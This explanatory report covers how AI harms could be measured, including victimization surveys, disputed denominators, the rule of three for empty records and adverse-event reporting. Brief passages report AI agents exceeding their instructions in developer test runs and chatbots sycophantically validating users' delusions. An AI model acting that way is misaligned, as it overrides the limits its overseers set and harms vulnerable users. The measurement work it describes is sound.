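Suicide statistics are more stable. The US rate was 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, and ChatGPT was not released until November of that year. But the rate had already risen 5 percent since 2020, which means more than 2,000 extra deaths a year in a country of about 330 million people. Chatbots could cause or prevent several hundred deaths a year without visibly changing the national trend.

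Studies that follow young people over time could show how chatbots affect their suicide risk, but *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found none. Nearly all the research it reviewed tests how chatbots respond to messages written by researchers. Such tests can reveal dangerous answers, but they can't show what happens to the people who receive them.

### Outcomes that nobody used to measure

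In 2019, statistical agencies had no reason to ask about emotional dependence on chatbots or delusions that develop in conversation with one. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to a support group, the Human Line Project. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusional beliefs and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of these. Four accounts described a suicide.

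The people in this sample chose to report harm, so the study can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they used these accounts because no surveillance data existed.

Starting a proper series would be difficult even now. The two clinicians who read each account agreed about delusions only 71 percent of the time, so a survey would need a clearer case definition. The results would also depend on who responded, since the share of accounts mentioning social isolation differed by 54 percentage points between those from users and those from people close to them.

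Among the 86 accounts that dated the harm, most placed its start between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. But chatbot use was also growing, and that alone could explain the cluster. With monthly figures from before April, researchers could at least have checked whether harm rose faster than use.

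Incident records are a poor substitute for baseline rates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* classified 316 of its 1,331 child-related incidents as sexualization and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. It warns against concluding that sexualization is the more common harm, because incident records are biased towards acute events. The paper uses "prevalence" to mean frequency within its own collection, which can't be converted into a rate among children.

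The paper states several other limits. Its sources are mostly in English, and it didn't record countries, so its figures don't describe children worldwide. Related events may appear as separate incidents. Every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or other third party rather than from a child. The lack of children's own accounts matters most for dependence, which a child may feel long before any adult notices.

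AI agents that exceed their instructions have an even shorter history. Anthropic searched its test runs and calculated a rate of intrusions, but there is no earlier rate to compare it with. Human employees exceed their authority too, but few employers log every action their staff take, so there isn't a good human baseline either. The federal definition of a control incident could start a time series if developers apply it consistently from now on.

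### When nobody is unexposed

Some effects of AI reach people who never use it. Someone who avoids chatbots still reads articles written with them, and may doubt a genuine video because fakes are common. Comparing users with non-users therefore underestimates these effects. Suppose 60 percent of people trusted the news before AI, and AI reduced this to 50 percent among users and 52 percent among everyone else. A survey taken afterwards would show a gap of two points, although trust among users had fallen by ten.

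Incident databases do not help here. The child-related study had a category for erosion of trust in public information, but none of its 1,331 incidents fell into it. This is probably because loss of trust rarely leads to a news story about a particular child, so the absence of incidents is not evidence that children's trust is intact.

Monitoring AI systems more closely wouldn't solve this either. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. One of their six categories of monitoring is large-scale impacts, which asks whether a system promotes "human flourishing". They describe three obstacles to it:

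- Researchers haven't settled on measures of benefit to people.
- Incident logs don't capture harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level".
- Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, nobody can reliably track its effects.

Rao and colleagues limit their report to AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, leaving out societal indicators and broader economic trends to keep the subject manageable. That is reasonable for a report on system monitoring, but a decline in public trust would show up mainly in the indicators it leaves out, so others have to collect them.

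### Why baselines are perishable

Such data are much harder to collect once most people use AI. If half the population doesn't use AI, a random survey of 1,000 people includes about 500 non-users, enough to estimate a percentage among them to within about 4 points. When adoption reaches 95 percent, the same survey includes only about 50 non-users, and the margin of error grows to about 14 points. The remaining non-users will also be unusual, perhaps older, poorer or more suspicious of technology, so differences between them and everyone else may have little to do with AI.

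People can adopt AI quickly. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys in which 32 percent of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share a year earlier, and 52 percent of US teenagers regularly used AI companions by spring 2025. A researcher who now wants to know how lonely teenagers were before AI companions will mostly have to rely on whatever teenagers were asked at the time.

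One measurement before adoption is better than none, but it takes several to tell the effect of AI from a trend already under way. The timing of the measurements also matters. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots handled conversations about suicide and self-harm better in 2025 than in 2024, based on OpenAI's figures for how often its models responded well. OpenAI published no such figures for models older than GPT-4o, so they assume a constant 60 percent failure rate from January 2024 to July 2025. If the older models were worse, safety improved more than they estimate.

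Researchers can reconstruct some baselines from archives, for example by rereading old court files or medical notes using a new case definition. But they can't go back to 2021 and ask people whether they trust what they see on video. For attitudes, habits and relationships, the only remaining option is to start measuring in places and age groups where AI adoption is still low.

### Disputed denominators

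Sometimes there is plenty of data but no agreement on what to divide by. Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in hospitals. The narrowest is the model inference, meaning any output the system produces, whether or not anyone sees it. The next is the AI-assisted decision, where the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is any patient encounter in which AI was active.

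The table shows an invented hospital where 60 patients come to harm each year. In the second year, the hospital installs software that doubles the number of background risk scores but has no effect on care.

| Denominator | Year 1 | Harms per 1,000 | Year 2 | Harms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inferences | 4 million | 0.015 | 8 million | 0.0075 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 | 1 |
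| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 3 | 20,000 | 3 |

If a hospital's AI runs twice as many inferences while the same number of patients come to harm, the rate of harm per inference halves, even though patients are no safer. Encounters are the easiest to count from existing records, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis. AI-assisted decisions seem the best compromise, and hospitals could count them if health records consistently flagged AI's involvement, but most don't yet. Even then, a rate per decision would miss harms that occur when the software fails to act. If it doesn't flag a patient with sepsis, it makes no recommendation, so there is no AI-assisted decision to link to the harm.

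Santoro also wants any such rate broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an acceptable average can hide a group that fares much worse.

Nobody knows how many hiring decisions involve AI. Santoro cites estimates that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, and that more than 90 percent of employers with such systems rely on them for first-cut decisions. But employers don't have to disclose when AI screens a candidate, and vendors don't report how many applications they process. It is also unclear what counts as a decision. If software ranks an applicant 400th and the recruiter reads only the first 50 applications, AI has arguably rejected that person without anyone recording a decision.

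Deepfakes could likewise be measured by the number of files made, people who see them or people they depict. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so a rate of harm per user would leave out the people at risk.

Wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match also lack a usable denominator. Mengesha and colleagues found two documented US cases a year from 2022 to 2024, and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over roughly five years. State and local police run most searches, but no one systematically collects their totals. The researchers instead used the share of cities whose police have the technology. The last survey, in 2020, found it in 54 of 268 cities, from which they extrapolated a share of 25 to 56 percent for 2025. A city can double its searches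 without changing this share, so they declined to say whether the risk per search was rising or falling.

### Attackers don't report their failures

Mengesha and colleagues classify a harm only if they can estimate how both the harm and the exposure to it are changing. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, or experts can't agree on one, they abstain. They abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and on deepfake investment scams. In both cases, the exposure is the number of attempts, and nobody sees most failed attempts.

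For cyberattacks, even the trend in harm was unclear. Verizon's annual reports show confirmed breaches in the financial sector rising from 927 to 1,300 between the two periods, while those at firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The fall may only mean that different organisations contributed data, and most breaches came from firms of unknown size. Among the large firms, about nine in ten recorded incidents were successful breaches. This is probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach, rather than because attackers succeed that often.

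No source separated breaches by whether AI was involved, so the researchers assumed that all sophisticated attackers now use it. The assumption may be true, but it rules out comparing attacks with and without AI.

For deepfake scams, the researchers had a better idea of whether harm was rising or falling. Complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose by about half between 2024 and 2025. For exposure, they had only security companies' figures, such as a fourfold rise in detected deepfakes from 2023 to 2024, which cover different periods and different kinds of attack. They could have divided complaints by the 249 million American adults who use the internet, but that number barely changes, so the rate would have followed the same trend as complaints. They suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would mean people are getting better at spotting these scams. They were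 right not to classify the trend based on that suspicion, because a regulator might have taken the result as a reason to relax.

### When the record is empty

Some harms are so rare that nobody has yet recorded one. An empty record still sets an upper limit on the rate. If each trial has a probability *p* of causing the harm, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5 percent:

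**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 test tasks without deleting a customer's files. The 95% upper limit on its deletion rate is about 3 in 10,000. If customers then give it 50 million tasks a year, it could delete files up to 15,000 times a year and still be consistent with that limit. To lower the limit to 50 deletions a year, the developer would need three million tests without a deletion.

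A clean record can give little reassurance. Anthropic's review found three intrusions in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. Had it found none, the upper limit on the rate would also have been 3/141,006. A developer that found no intrusions in that many runs therefore couldn't rule out the rate Anthropic observed.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that testers notice every event. If testers notice only half of the events, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If the 10,000 tests are 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, the developer may learn little more from them than from 100 tests. For disasters, years may be the only trials available to count. Four years without a disaster are compatible with an average of up to 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months, and that assumes AI systems and their uses stayed the same throughout.

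### What is missing for each harm

The table shows which parts of the measurement exist for each harm. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and the last column gives a design that could produce an estimate.

| Harm | Discrete event? | Does the victim know? | Can AI's role be seen? | Is exposure counted? | Pre-AI series? | Possible design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake investment scams | Yes | Usually, once the money is gone | Rarely | No, failed attempts go unseen | Yes, with no AI label before 2025 | Victimization survey |
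| AI-generated sexual images of children | Yes | Often not | Sometimes | No | Yes, with no AI label before 2023 | Capture-recapture |
| Suicide after chatbot use | Yes | Relatives may find out | Only from chat logs | Partly, by companies | Yes | Comparison with background rates |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | No | Often not | Yes | Partly, by companies | No | Repeated survey of a random sample |
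| Agents exceeding their instructions | Yes | Often not | Yes, in developers' logs | In developers' logs | No | Random sampling of logs |
| Loss of trust in shared information | No | No | No | Nearly everyone is exposed | Partly, in opinion surveys | Comparison of early and late adopters |
| Harm from clinical AI | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely, in current records | No, the unit is disputed | Yes, for adverse events in general | Adverse-event reports plus a controlled comparison |
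| Discrimination by hiring software | Yes, but often unrecorded | Rarely | Rarely | No | Partly | Paired test |
| Wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition match | Yes | Knows of the arrest, perhaps not the cause | Sometimes, in court files | No | No usable series | Capture-recapture |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No, failed attacks go unseen | Yes, with changing contributors | Capture-recapture, for successful breaches only |
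| Mass-casualty AI accident | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, after an investigation | Rarely | No events to count | Sampling of logs for near misses, with 3/*n* as the limit if there are none |

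## Surveys of victims, the method built for crime

In the 1960s, American officials learned about crime much as people now learn about AI incidents, from the cases that someone chose to report. Police departments sent the FBI monthly totals for seven kinds of crime. According to the National Research Council's *Surveying Victims* (2008), those totals covered only part of the country and included no information about victims, and many people feared that police manipulated the figures. Criminologists called the crimes missing from the totals the "dark figure" and suspected there were many, but couldn't say how many.

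The President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice hired the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) to survey 10,000 households about crimes against them. The commission reported in 1967 that burglaries were about three times as common as police figures showed. Aggravated assaults and thefts of more than $50 were twice as common, and robberies were 50 percent more common. So the police figures included roughly one in three burglaries and two in three robberies.

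The commission wanted surveys to supplement police figures. When the Census Bureau began planning a permanent survey in 1968, its list of possible purposes included an independent check on the police and an index of changes in how often people report crime. A survey can do both because interviewers first ask about the crime and then whether anyone told the police. This measures the harm rate and the first part of the recording probability separately, which no incident database can do. The permanent survey, now called the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), began in 1973.

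### How the NCVS works

The Census Bureau runs the survey for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Justice Department. It draws the sample from a national list of addresses, called the sampling frame. It first selects large metropolitan areas, counties or groups of counties, then picks addresses within them. In a typical year, interviewers speak to about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in 150,000 households.

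The National Crime Victimization Survey can't select anyone outside its sampling frame. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) lists prisoners, hospital patients and people on military bases as excluded. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *NCVS Redesign Split Sample Supporting Statement B* (2023) also lists people living in domestic violence shelters, who are among the most likely victims of assault.

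The interview has two stages. First, the interviewer reads out screening questions that prompt people to remember events. The questions describe ordinary things that might have happened, so nobody has to know the legal difference between robbery and burglary. Then, for each event a person reports, the interviewer fills in an incident form covering when and where it happened, any weapon, injury or loss, what the victim noticed about the offender, and whether the police found out. These details, rather than the screening answers, determine how the survey classifies the crime.

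People forget minor events quickly, so the questions cover only the six months before the month of the interview. A shorter period would reduce forgetting, but each interview would uncover fewer crimes, so the survey would need more interviews. The 2024 survey covers crimes from July 2023 to November 2024, because someone interviewed in January 2024 describes July to December 2023.

People also tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were. Someone whose car was stolen eight months ago may remember the theft as happening within the past six. Survey researchers call this telescoping, and repeat interviews limit it. Each household stays in the sample for three and a half years and has seven interviews, one every six months. If a family describes the same car theft in January and again in July, the interviewer can compare the accounts and count it once. The previous interview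 also gives people a landmark for dating events. The first interview has no such landmark, so telescoping is most likely there.

Some people suffer the same crime so often that they can't describe each occasion. The interviewer records these crimes as a series, asks how many there were and takes details of the latest one. The survey counts up to ten events per series. In 2024, each person interviewed represented about 2,600 others, so one respondent who reported 200 assaults would have added more than 500,000 to the national total, or 8 percent of all violent crime. With the cap, that person adds about 26,000. The cap makes the total steadier, but it undercounts crimes against people who live with constant abuse.

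Repeat victims also explain why the survey publishes more than one rate. Tapp and Coen estimate that 4.2 million people suffered 6.7 million violent crimes in 2024, or 14.5 victims and 23.3 crimes per 1,000 people. A survey of AI harms would need both figures to distinguish one person whom a stalker harasses with dozens of fake images from dozens of people with one image each.

### How much crime reaches the police

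In 2024, victims said the police learned of 11.2 of the 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people, or about 48 percent. The share known to police varied by type of crime, from 75 percent of vehicle thefts and 73 percent of robberies to 40 percent of simple assaults, 25 percent of other household thefts and 24 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. Vehicle theft probably ranks so high because insurers expect a police report. Victims who did not go to the police gave reasons such as fear of reprisal, doubt that the police would help, or a belief that the matter was private or trivial.

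These shares can change quickly. The estimated share of robberies that police learned of rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 73 percent in 2024. The estimated rate of all robberies fell from 2.6 to 2.2 per 1,000 people, while the rate of robberies known to the police rose from 1.1 to 1.6. Neither change in the rates was statistically significant, so both may be noise, but without the survey nobody could examine whether the two rates had moved in opposite directions.

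### What happens when the questions change

A survey has its own version of the recording probability, because some victims don't remember or mention what happened. Better questions uncover more of these crimes. A 1992 redesign raised measured rates, particularly for violent crimes that victims are reluctant to mention or don't think of as crimes, so Tapp and Coen compare only data collected since then.

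By 2024 that questionnaire was out of date. Lohr points out in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that it still asked about thefts of car stereos, VCRs and compact discs. The Bureau of Justice Statistics developed a replacement, used interviews to check that people understood the questions, and compared it with the old version in a national field test from October 2019 to March 2020. In 2024 the bureau randomly assigned half the sample to the old questionnaire and half to the new one.

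Because the versions were assigned at random, any large difference between the halves must come from the questions and procedures. The table combines the old results with those from the new version in Truman and Tapp (2026), *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. Rates are per 1,000 people for violent crimes and per 1,000 households for property crimes.

| Crime | Share known to police | Old questions, 2024 | New questions, 2024 | Difference |
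|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 48% | 23.3 | 28.7 | +23% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% | 2.0 | 3.2 | +60% |
| Simple assault | 40% | 14.4 | 18.8 | +31% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 4.7 | 4.5 | −4% |
| Robbery | 73% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Burglary or trespassing | 41% | 12.0 | 14.0 | +17% |
| Vehicle theft | 75% | 6.3 | 8.9 | +41% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 79.3 | 104.6 | +32% |

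Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the survey's new version generally finds more of the crimes that often go unreported. The violent crimes fit this pattern well, but vehicle theft doesn't, because its measured rate rose by 41 percent even though victims report it more often than any other crime in the table.

Since January 2025, everyone has answered the new questions. An analyst who joined the old series to the new one would see household theft rise by 7 percent, from 79.3 in 2024 to 85.2 in 2025. The new questions alone show a 19 percent fall, from 104.6 to 85.2. Splitting the sample made the margins of error considerably wider than the full sample would have given, but it prevented that mistake. Lohr suggests that researchers might also use the split sample to build a model linking the old series to the new, though the accuracy of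 the result would depend on the model.

### Fewer people answer

According to Lohr, the share of selected people who answered the NCVS fell from close to 90 percent in 1993 to about 49 percent in 2024. In 2024, 60 percent of households took part, and 81 percent of the eligible people in them gave an interview. In 2025 those figures were 53 and 78 percent, so about 41 percent of selected people answered. A lapse in government funding stopped interviews in October and November 2025, so the statisticians had to use four months of data to represent the second half of the year.

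Low response causes bias only if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Weighting corrects for known differences, such as too few young men in the sample, but it can't correct for young men who were victims being harder to reach than those who weren't. The worry is greatest for people aged 18 to 24. They usually have the highest rates of victimization, and only about 40 percent of them responded in 2024.

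Suppose that people who don't respond suffer twice as much crime as people who do. The survey would then understate crime by about 9 percent with a 90 percent response rate, and by 34 percent with a 49 percent response rate. If crime had stayed constant while response fell from 90 to 49 percent, the measured rate would have dropped by 27 percent. Nobody knows whether non-respondents really suffer more crime, and the usual margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Victimization surveys, like incident databases, can therefore show changes that didn't happen. But survey response rates are public, while the people who choose what enters an incident database publish nothing comparable.

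### What scam surveys add to complaint counts

Fraud is the AI-related harm that best suits this method, because most people who lose money eventually notice. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults for the Stop Scams Alliance. Gallup drew them from a panel it had recruited by random sampling and questioned them by web and mail in January and February 2026 (Malek Ash, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, 2026).

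The survey asked whether, during 2025, a scammer had tricked the respondent or someone else in their household into losing money or giving access to a financial account. Six percent said they had personally lost money, which corresponds to 15.1 million adults. Another 4 percent said it had happened to someone else in their household. Gallup's definition of a scam excludes identity theft and card fraud unless the offender tricked the victim directly.

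The FBI received about a million complaints in 2025 about internet crime of every kind, or roughly one for every 15 victims in Gallup's estimate. Gallup estimates that victims lost $68 billion. Losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, came to $16 billion, or 24 percent of Gallup's figure, although victims reported only 13 percent of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The share of losses may be higher because people report large losses more often, but the agencies and Gallup also cover somewhat different scams.

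The estimate of the number of victims is more reliable than the estimate of the money lost. Half the losses fell between $125 and $2,000. The median was $500, but a few much larger losses raised the mean to $5,578. Each respondent represented roughly 50,000 adults, so a single $100,000 loss could add about $5 billion to the total. Gallup counted only the costliest scam in each household, which lowers the total. Telescoping, where respondents remember older scams as more recent than they were, raises it, because Gallup asked once about a whole year and had no earlier interview to compare with. If respondents misdated scams from the last two months of 2024 to 2025, the estimate would be about a sixth too high.

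A second survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, which conducted the 1967 survey, interviewed 1,133 adults in February 2026 (AP-NORC, 2026). Seventeen percent said a scammer had at some time got money from them, compared with 24 percent in Gallup's survey. AP-NORC asked only about scams through texts, calls, emails, online messages and online advertisements, while Gallup asked about any scammer at any time in adult life. Someone who paid a dishonest roofer at the door could answer yes to Gallup and no to AP-NORC.

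The survey results are much more consistent on where victims go for help. The table also includes AARP (2026), in which an organisation for older Americans asked fraud victims about reporting. The Gallup figures for banks and police come from a newspaper, The Journal.

| Share of victims who told | Gallup | AP-NORC | AARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank or other financial institution | 55% | 58% | |
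| State or local police | 18% | 28% | 25% (local only) |
| The FTC, FBI or other federal law enforcement | 13% | 15% | 14% |

AP-NORC's figures come from 341 people, some of whom gave away personal information but no money. Even so, in three surveys, 13 to 15 percent of victims reported to the federal government, so an official count probably misses at least five in six scams.

Gallup also asked victims who hadn't formally reported why they hadn't. It found that 75 percent didn't believe reporting would help them recover their money, and 64 percent didn't think it would help stop future scams. The Journal adds that 58 percent were unsure where to report. AP-NORC asked all adults about their knowledge of how to report scams and their trust in law enforcement, but it didn't ask victims for their reasons. Only 25 percent of adults were very or extremely confident that they would know how to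 report a scam to state or federal law enforcement, compared with 55 percent for banks. Only 24 percent had a good deal of trust in federal law enforcement to help people who report.

A government could address most of these reasons, for example with a simpler form and a refund scheme. If complaints then rose, an annual survey would show whether there were more victims or only more of them reporting.

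### Can victims tell that AI was involved?

None of AP-NORC's eleven questions about scams mentions AI. If AP-NORC added "Did the scammer use AI?", the answers would be hard to interpret, because a well-made cloned voice sounds like the real person and a badly translated email from a human may look machine-made.

The NCVS has long had a milder form of this problem. It asks victims about the sex, age and race of offenders, and it labels the answers as perceptions. In 2024 victims couldn't tell the offender's sex in 8 percent of violent incidents, age in 17 percent, and race or ethnicity in 19 percent. Many of these victims had at least seen the offender. People who have only read a scammer's messages or heard a voice on the phone are likely to know much less about how the scammer produced them.

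Wrong guesses can distort a trend as well as a level. Suppose scammers used AI against 200 of every 1,000 victims. If 40 percent of those 200 recognise it and 10 percent of the other 800 wrongly suspect it, the survey records 160 AI scams, half of them false. Then a year of news stories about deepfakes makes everyone more suspicious, and those shares rise to 60 and 20 percent. The survey now records 280 AI scams, a 75 percent increase, although the true number is still 200.

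Questions about things victims can observe are safer. In a typical voice-cloning scam, a caller sounds like a relative in trouble, and the real relative later says they never called. The victim can report both facts without knowing whether AI was used. AP-NORC found that 14 percent of adults who receive scam attempts had encountered someone impersonating a friend or relative in the past few years. Human impostors account for some of these attempts, so the figure doesn't measure AI fraud, but it does provide a baseline. A sharp rise in calls that sound like a particular relative would be good evidence that voice cloning was spreading.

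Researchers could also ask some victims to hand over messages, recordings or videos for experts to examine, and compare the experts' findings with what the victims believed. This would work better for images and emails than for telephone calls, which few people record. The experts would make mistakes too, and the victims who kept the evidence might not resemble those who deleted it.

Sexual deepfakes pose a different difficulty because victims may never see them. A person who does see a nude image of herself that she never posed for knows that someone faked it, whatever software they used. The girls in Almendralejo were victims from the moment their classmates made the images, but a survey could count them only after they found out. Such a survey measures only the victimization people know about, so its results could rise simply because schools got better at telling pupils what had happened.

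Age and privacy also matter more here. The NCVS interviews people aged 12 and older, so it would miss younger children. A teenager is unlikely to describe a sexual image of herself aloud if her parents are in the next room, so it would make sense to let her answer on a screen that nobody else can see. Interviewers would need support ready for children who disclose abuse.

### Designing an AI module

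Researchers could add a module, or block of questions, about AI harms to an existing survey. It could follow the order of the NCVS interview, asking first about the event, then about the details and only then about AI. Opening with AI would capture events people already blame on AI but miss those they never connected with it. It would also encourage people who worry about AI to report vaguely remembered events as AI harms. The wording below is a proposal, not the text of an existing survey.

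| Stage | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | In the past six months, has someone pretended to be another person or an organisation and got you to send money? | Finds scams of every kind |
| Screening | In the past six months, have you seen or heard about a nude or sexual image that seemed to show you but that you never posed for? | Finds victims of fake images who know about them |
| Incident form | When did it happen, and how did you find out? | Removes old events and mistaken answers |
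| Incident form | What did you see or hear: text, a voice, a photograph, a video, a live video call? Did it seem to be someone you know? | Records facts the victim could observe |
| Incident form | How much did you lose, and whom did you tell? | Measures severity and the recording probability |
| AI question | Do you think someone used AI or other software to make or alter any of it: definitely, probably, probably not, definitely not, or don't know? | Records the victim's perception, with room for doubt |
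| AI question | What makes you think so? | Separates evidence from suspicion |

The first five questions produce useful statistics even if the answers about AI turn out to be worthless. They would also age better, because people will still understand a question about someone pretending to be their son in twenty years, when a question about "deepfakes" could sound as dated as one about VCRs does now. The designers could test how much the order matters by randomly giving some respondents a version that mentions AI at the start, as the NCVS did with its old and new questionnaires.

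### How many people to ask

The necessary sample depends mainly on how rare the harm is. If a share *p* of the population are victims and the survey asks *n* randomly chosen people, the standard error, which measures the typical chance error in the estimate, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing it by *p* gives the relative standard error, *r*. Solving for the sample size gives:

***n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)**

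If a harm affects 0.1 percent of people, a survey needs about 25,000 respondents to estimate its prevalence with a relative standard error of 20 percent (*n* = 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.04)). A sample of that size should contain about 25 victims, with a standard error of 5. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.14 percent.

Real surveys need more people than simple random samples do, because they sample in clusters and weight some answers more than others. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to reach the same precision. AP-NORC's survey of 1,133 people has a margin of error of 4.0 percentage points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.9. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a design effect of about 1.9. With the same design, a survey of the 0.1 percent harm would need roughly 47,000 people.

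Existing polls are far too small for this. Gallup's sample would contain about five victims of such a harm, and AP-NORC's would contain one. Even a sample of 25,000 would be too small to track yearly changes, because the number of victims in it would have to rise from 25 to about 41 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A full NCVS sample of 240,000 would contain about 240 victims, enough for a relative standard error of 6 or 7 percent before accounting for any design effect.

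### When false answers outnumber true ones

A larger sample doesn't correct for people who say yes by mistake. Some misread the question, some click at random to finish quickly, and some describe events from years ago. AP-NORC removed 93 interviews because people had skipped at least half the questions, rushed through, or given the same answer to every item in every grid. These checks remove the worst cases but miss others.

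Suppose 0.5 percent of people who were never victims say they were. A survey of 25,000 people that includes 25 real victims would also count about 125 false ones. The estimated prevalence would be 0.6 percent, six times the true rate of 0.1 percent. Surveying 250,000 people would give the same estimate with a smaller margin of error, making it look more reliable without correcting it.

The next table applies the same error rate to harms of different frequency. It assumes that every real victim says yes.

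| True prevalence | People needed for a 20% relative standard error | Measured prevalence | Share of "yes" answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 390 | 6.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 2,500 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 0.51% | 2% |

False "yes" answers are a minor problem when a harm affects 6 percent of people, about the level of scams in Gallup's survey, but at 0.1 percent they make both the level and the trend unreliable. If the number of real victims doubled from 25 to 50, "yes" answers would rise only from 150 to 175, or 17 percent, and most readers would take that for noise.

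Researchers can correct for false answers by subtracting them only if they know the rate of false answers very precisely. If that rate is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 percent, then between 100 and 150 of the 150 answers are false, and the number of real victims is between 0 and 50.

The incident form is a better remedy. Interviewers would contact all 150 people who said yes and ask what happened, when, and how they found out. This costs little compared with screening 25,000 people. If it removed 95 percent of the false answers, about six would remain alongside the 25 real cases, and the estimate would be 24 percent too high instead of 500 percent. The follow-up would also lose some real victims who didn't want to talk about the incident again. An online poll that publishes the percentage of people who ticked a box for a rare AI harm, without follow-up, may measure little besides careless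 answers.

Attaching the module to the NCVS would provide the sample, the incident form and the repeat interviews. The survey already carries occasional supplements on special topics. Its standard list of crimes doesn't include fraud, so the module would need its own screening questions on scams. The crime survey of England and Wales was also late to add fraud. The module could measure only harms that people can perceive, so it would miss job applicants who don't know that software rejected them. For scams and fake images that victims have seen, the first round of interviews would set a baseline, and a second round six months later could begin to correct it for telescoping.

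## Adverse-event reports and background rates, the method built for medicines

Someone who falls ill after taking a new medicine usually can't tell whether the medicine caused the illness. A victim survey wouldn't settle the question, because the answer depends on how often people fall ill without the medicine. Drug regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions, knowing that most cases go unreported, and look for unusual patterns. They then compare the number of cases with the number that would have occurred anyway. Psychiatrists face the same question about psychosis after heavy chatbot use and have started to search health records for cases.

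### Warnings from incomplete reports

Most countries have such a system because of thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. In 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz and the Australian obstetrician William McBride separately linked it to babies born with severe malformations, by which time it had injured thousands of children. In a letter of only a few sentences to *The Lancet*, McBride reported that almost 20 percent of the babies whose mothers took the drug had multiple severe abnormalities, compared with a baseline of about 1.5 percent of all babies who had an abnormality of any kind.

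By 1964 Britain and Australia were collecting spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists or patients choose to send without being asked. Researchers need a second, more thorough count to learn how many reactions such a system misses. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), gathered studies that had one, for example from intensive monitoring in a hospital, and calculated the share of reactions that never reached the authorities. The median was 94 percent, or about one reaction reported for every 17 that occurred. The share varies a great deal, so multiplying every count of reports by 17 would be a mistake.

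Doctors don't reliably report even the worst reactions. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of skin die and peel away, and many patients don't survive. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues studied Canadian cases in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*. Hospitals had 674 cases in six years, and only 4 percent of them, about 27, reached the national monitoring programme, according to Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022) in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

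The 674 may be too high. Mittmann and colleagues give an incidence of 0.4 to 1.3 cases per million people a year, which would mean 72 to 234 cases over six years in a country of roughly 30 million. Some of the hospital cases may have been other skin conditions. If there were really 234, doctors still reported only about 12 percent of them.

Other hospitals do much better. At one Australian hospital that Aung and colleagues discuss, staff reported 72 percent of 81 severe skin reactions. A difference in the number of reports from two hospitals may therefore reflect how readily their staff report more than which medicines their patients take. When researchers asked doctors why they hadn't reported a reaction, 76 percent said it was already well known, 71 percent that it was too trivial and 66 percent that they weren't sure the drug had caused it. Patients often don't know that they can report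 reactions. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found this lack of awareness in 10 of the 13 studies they reviewed.

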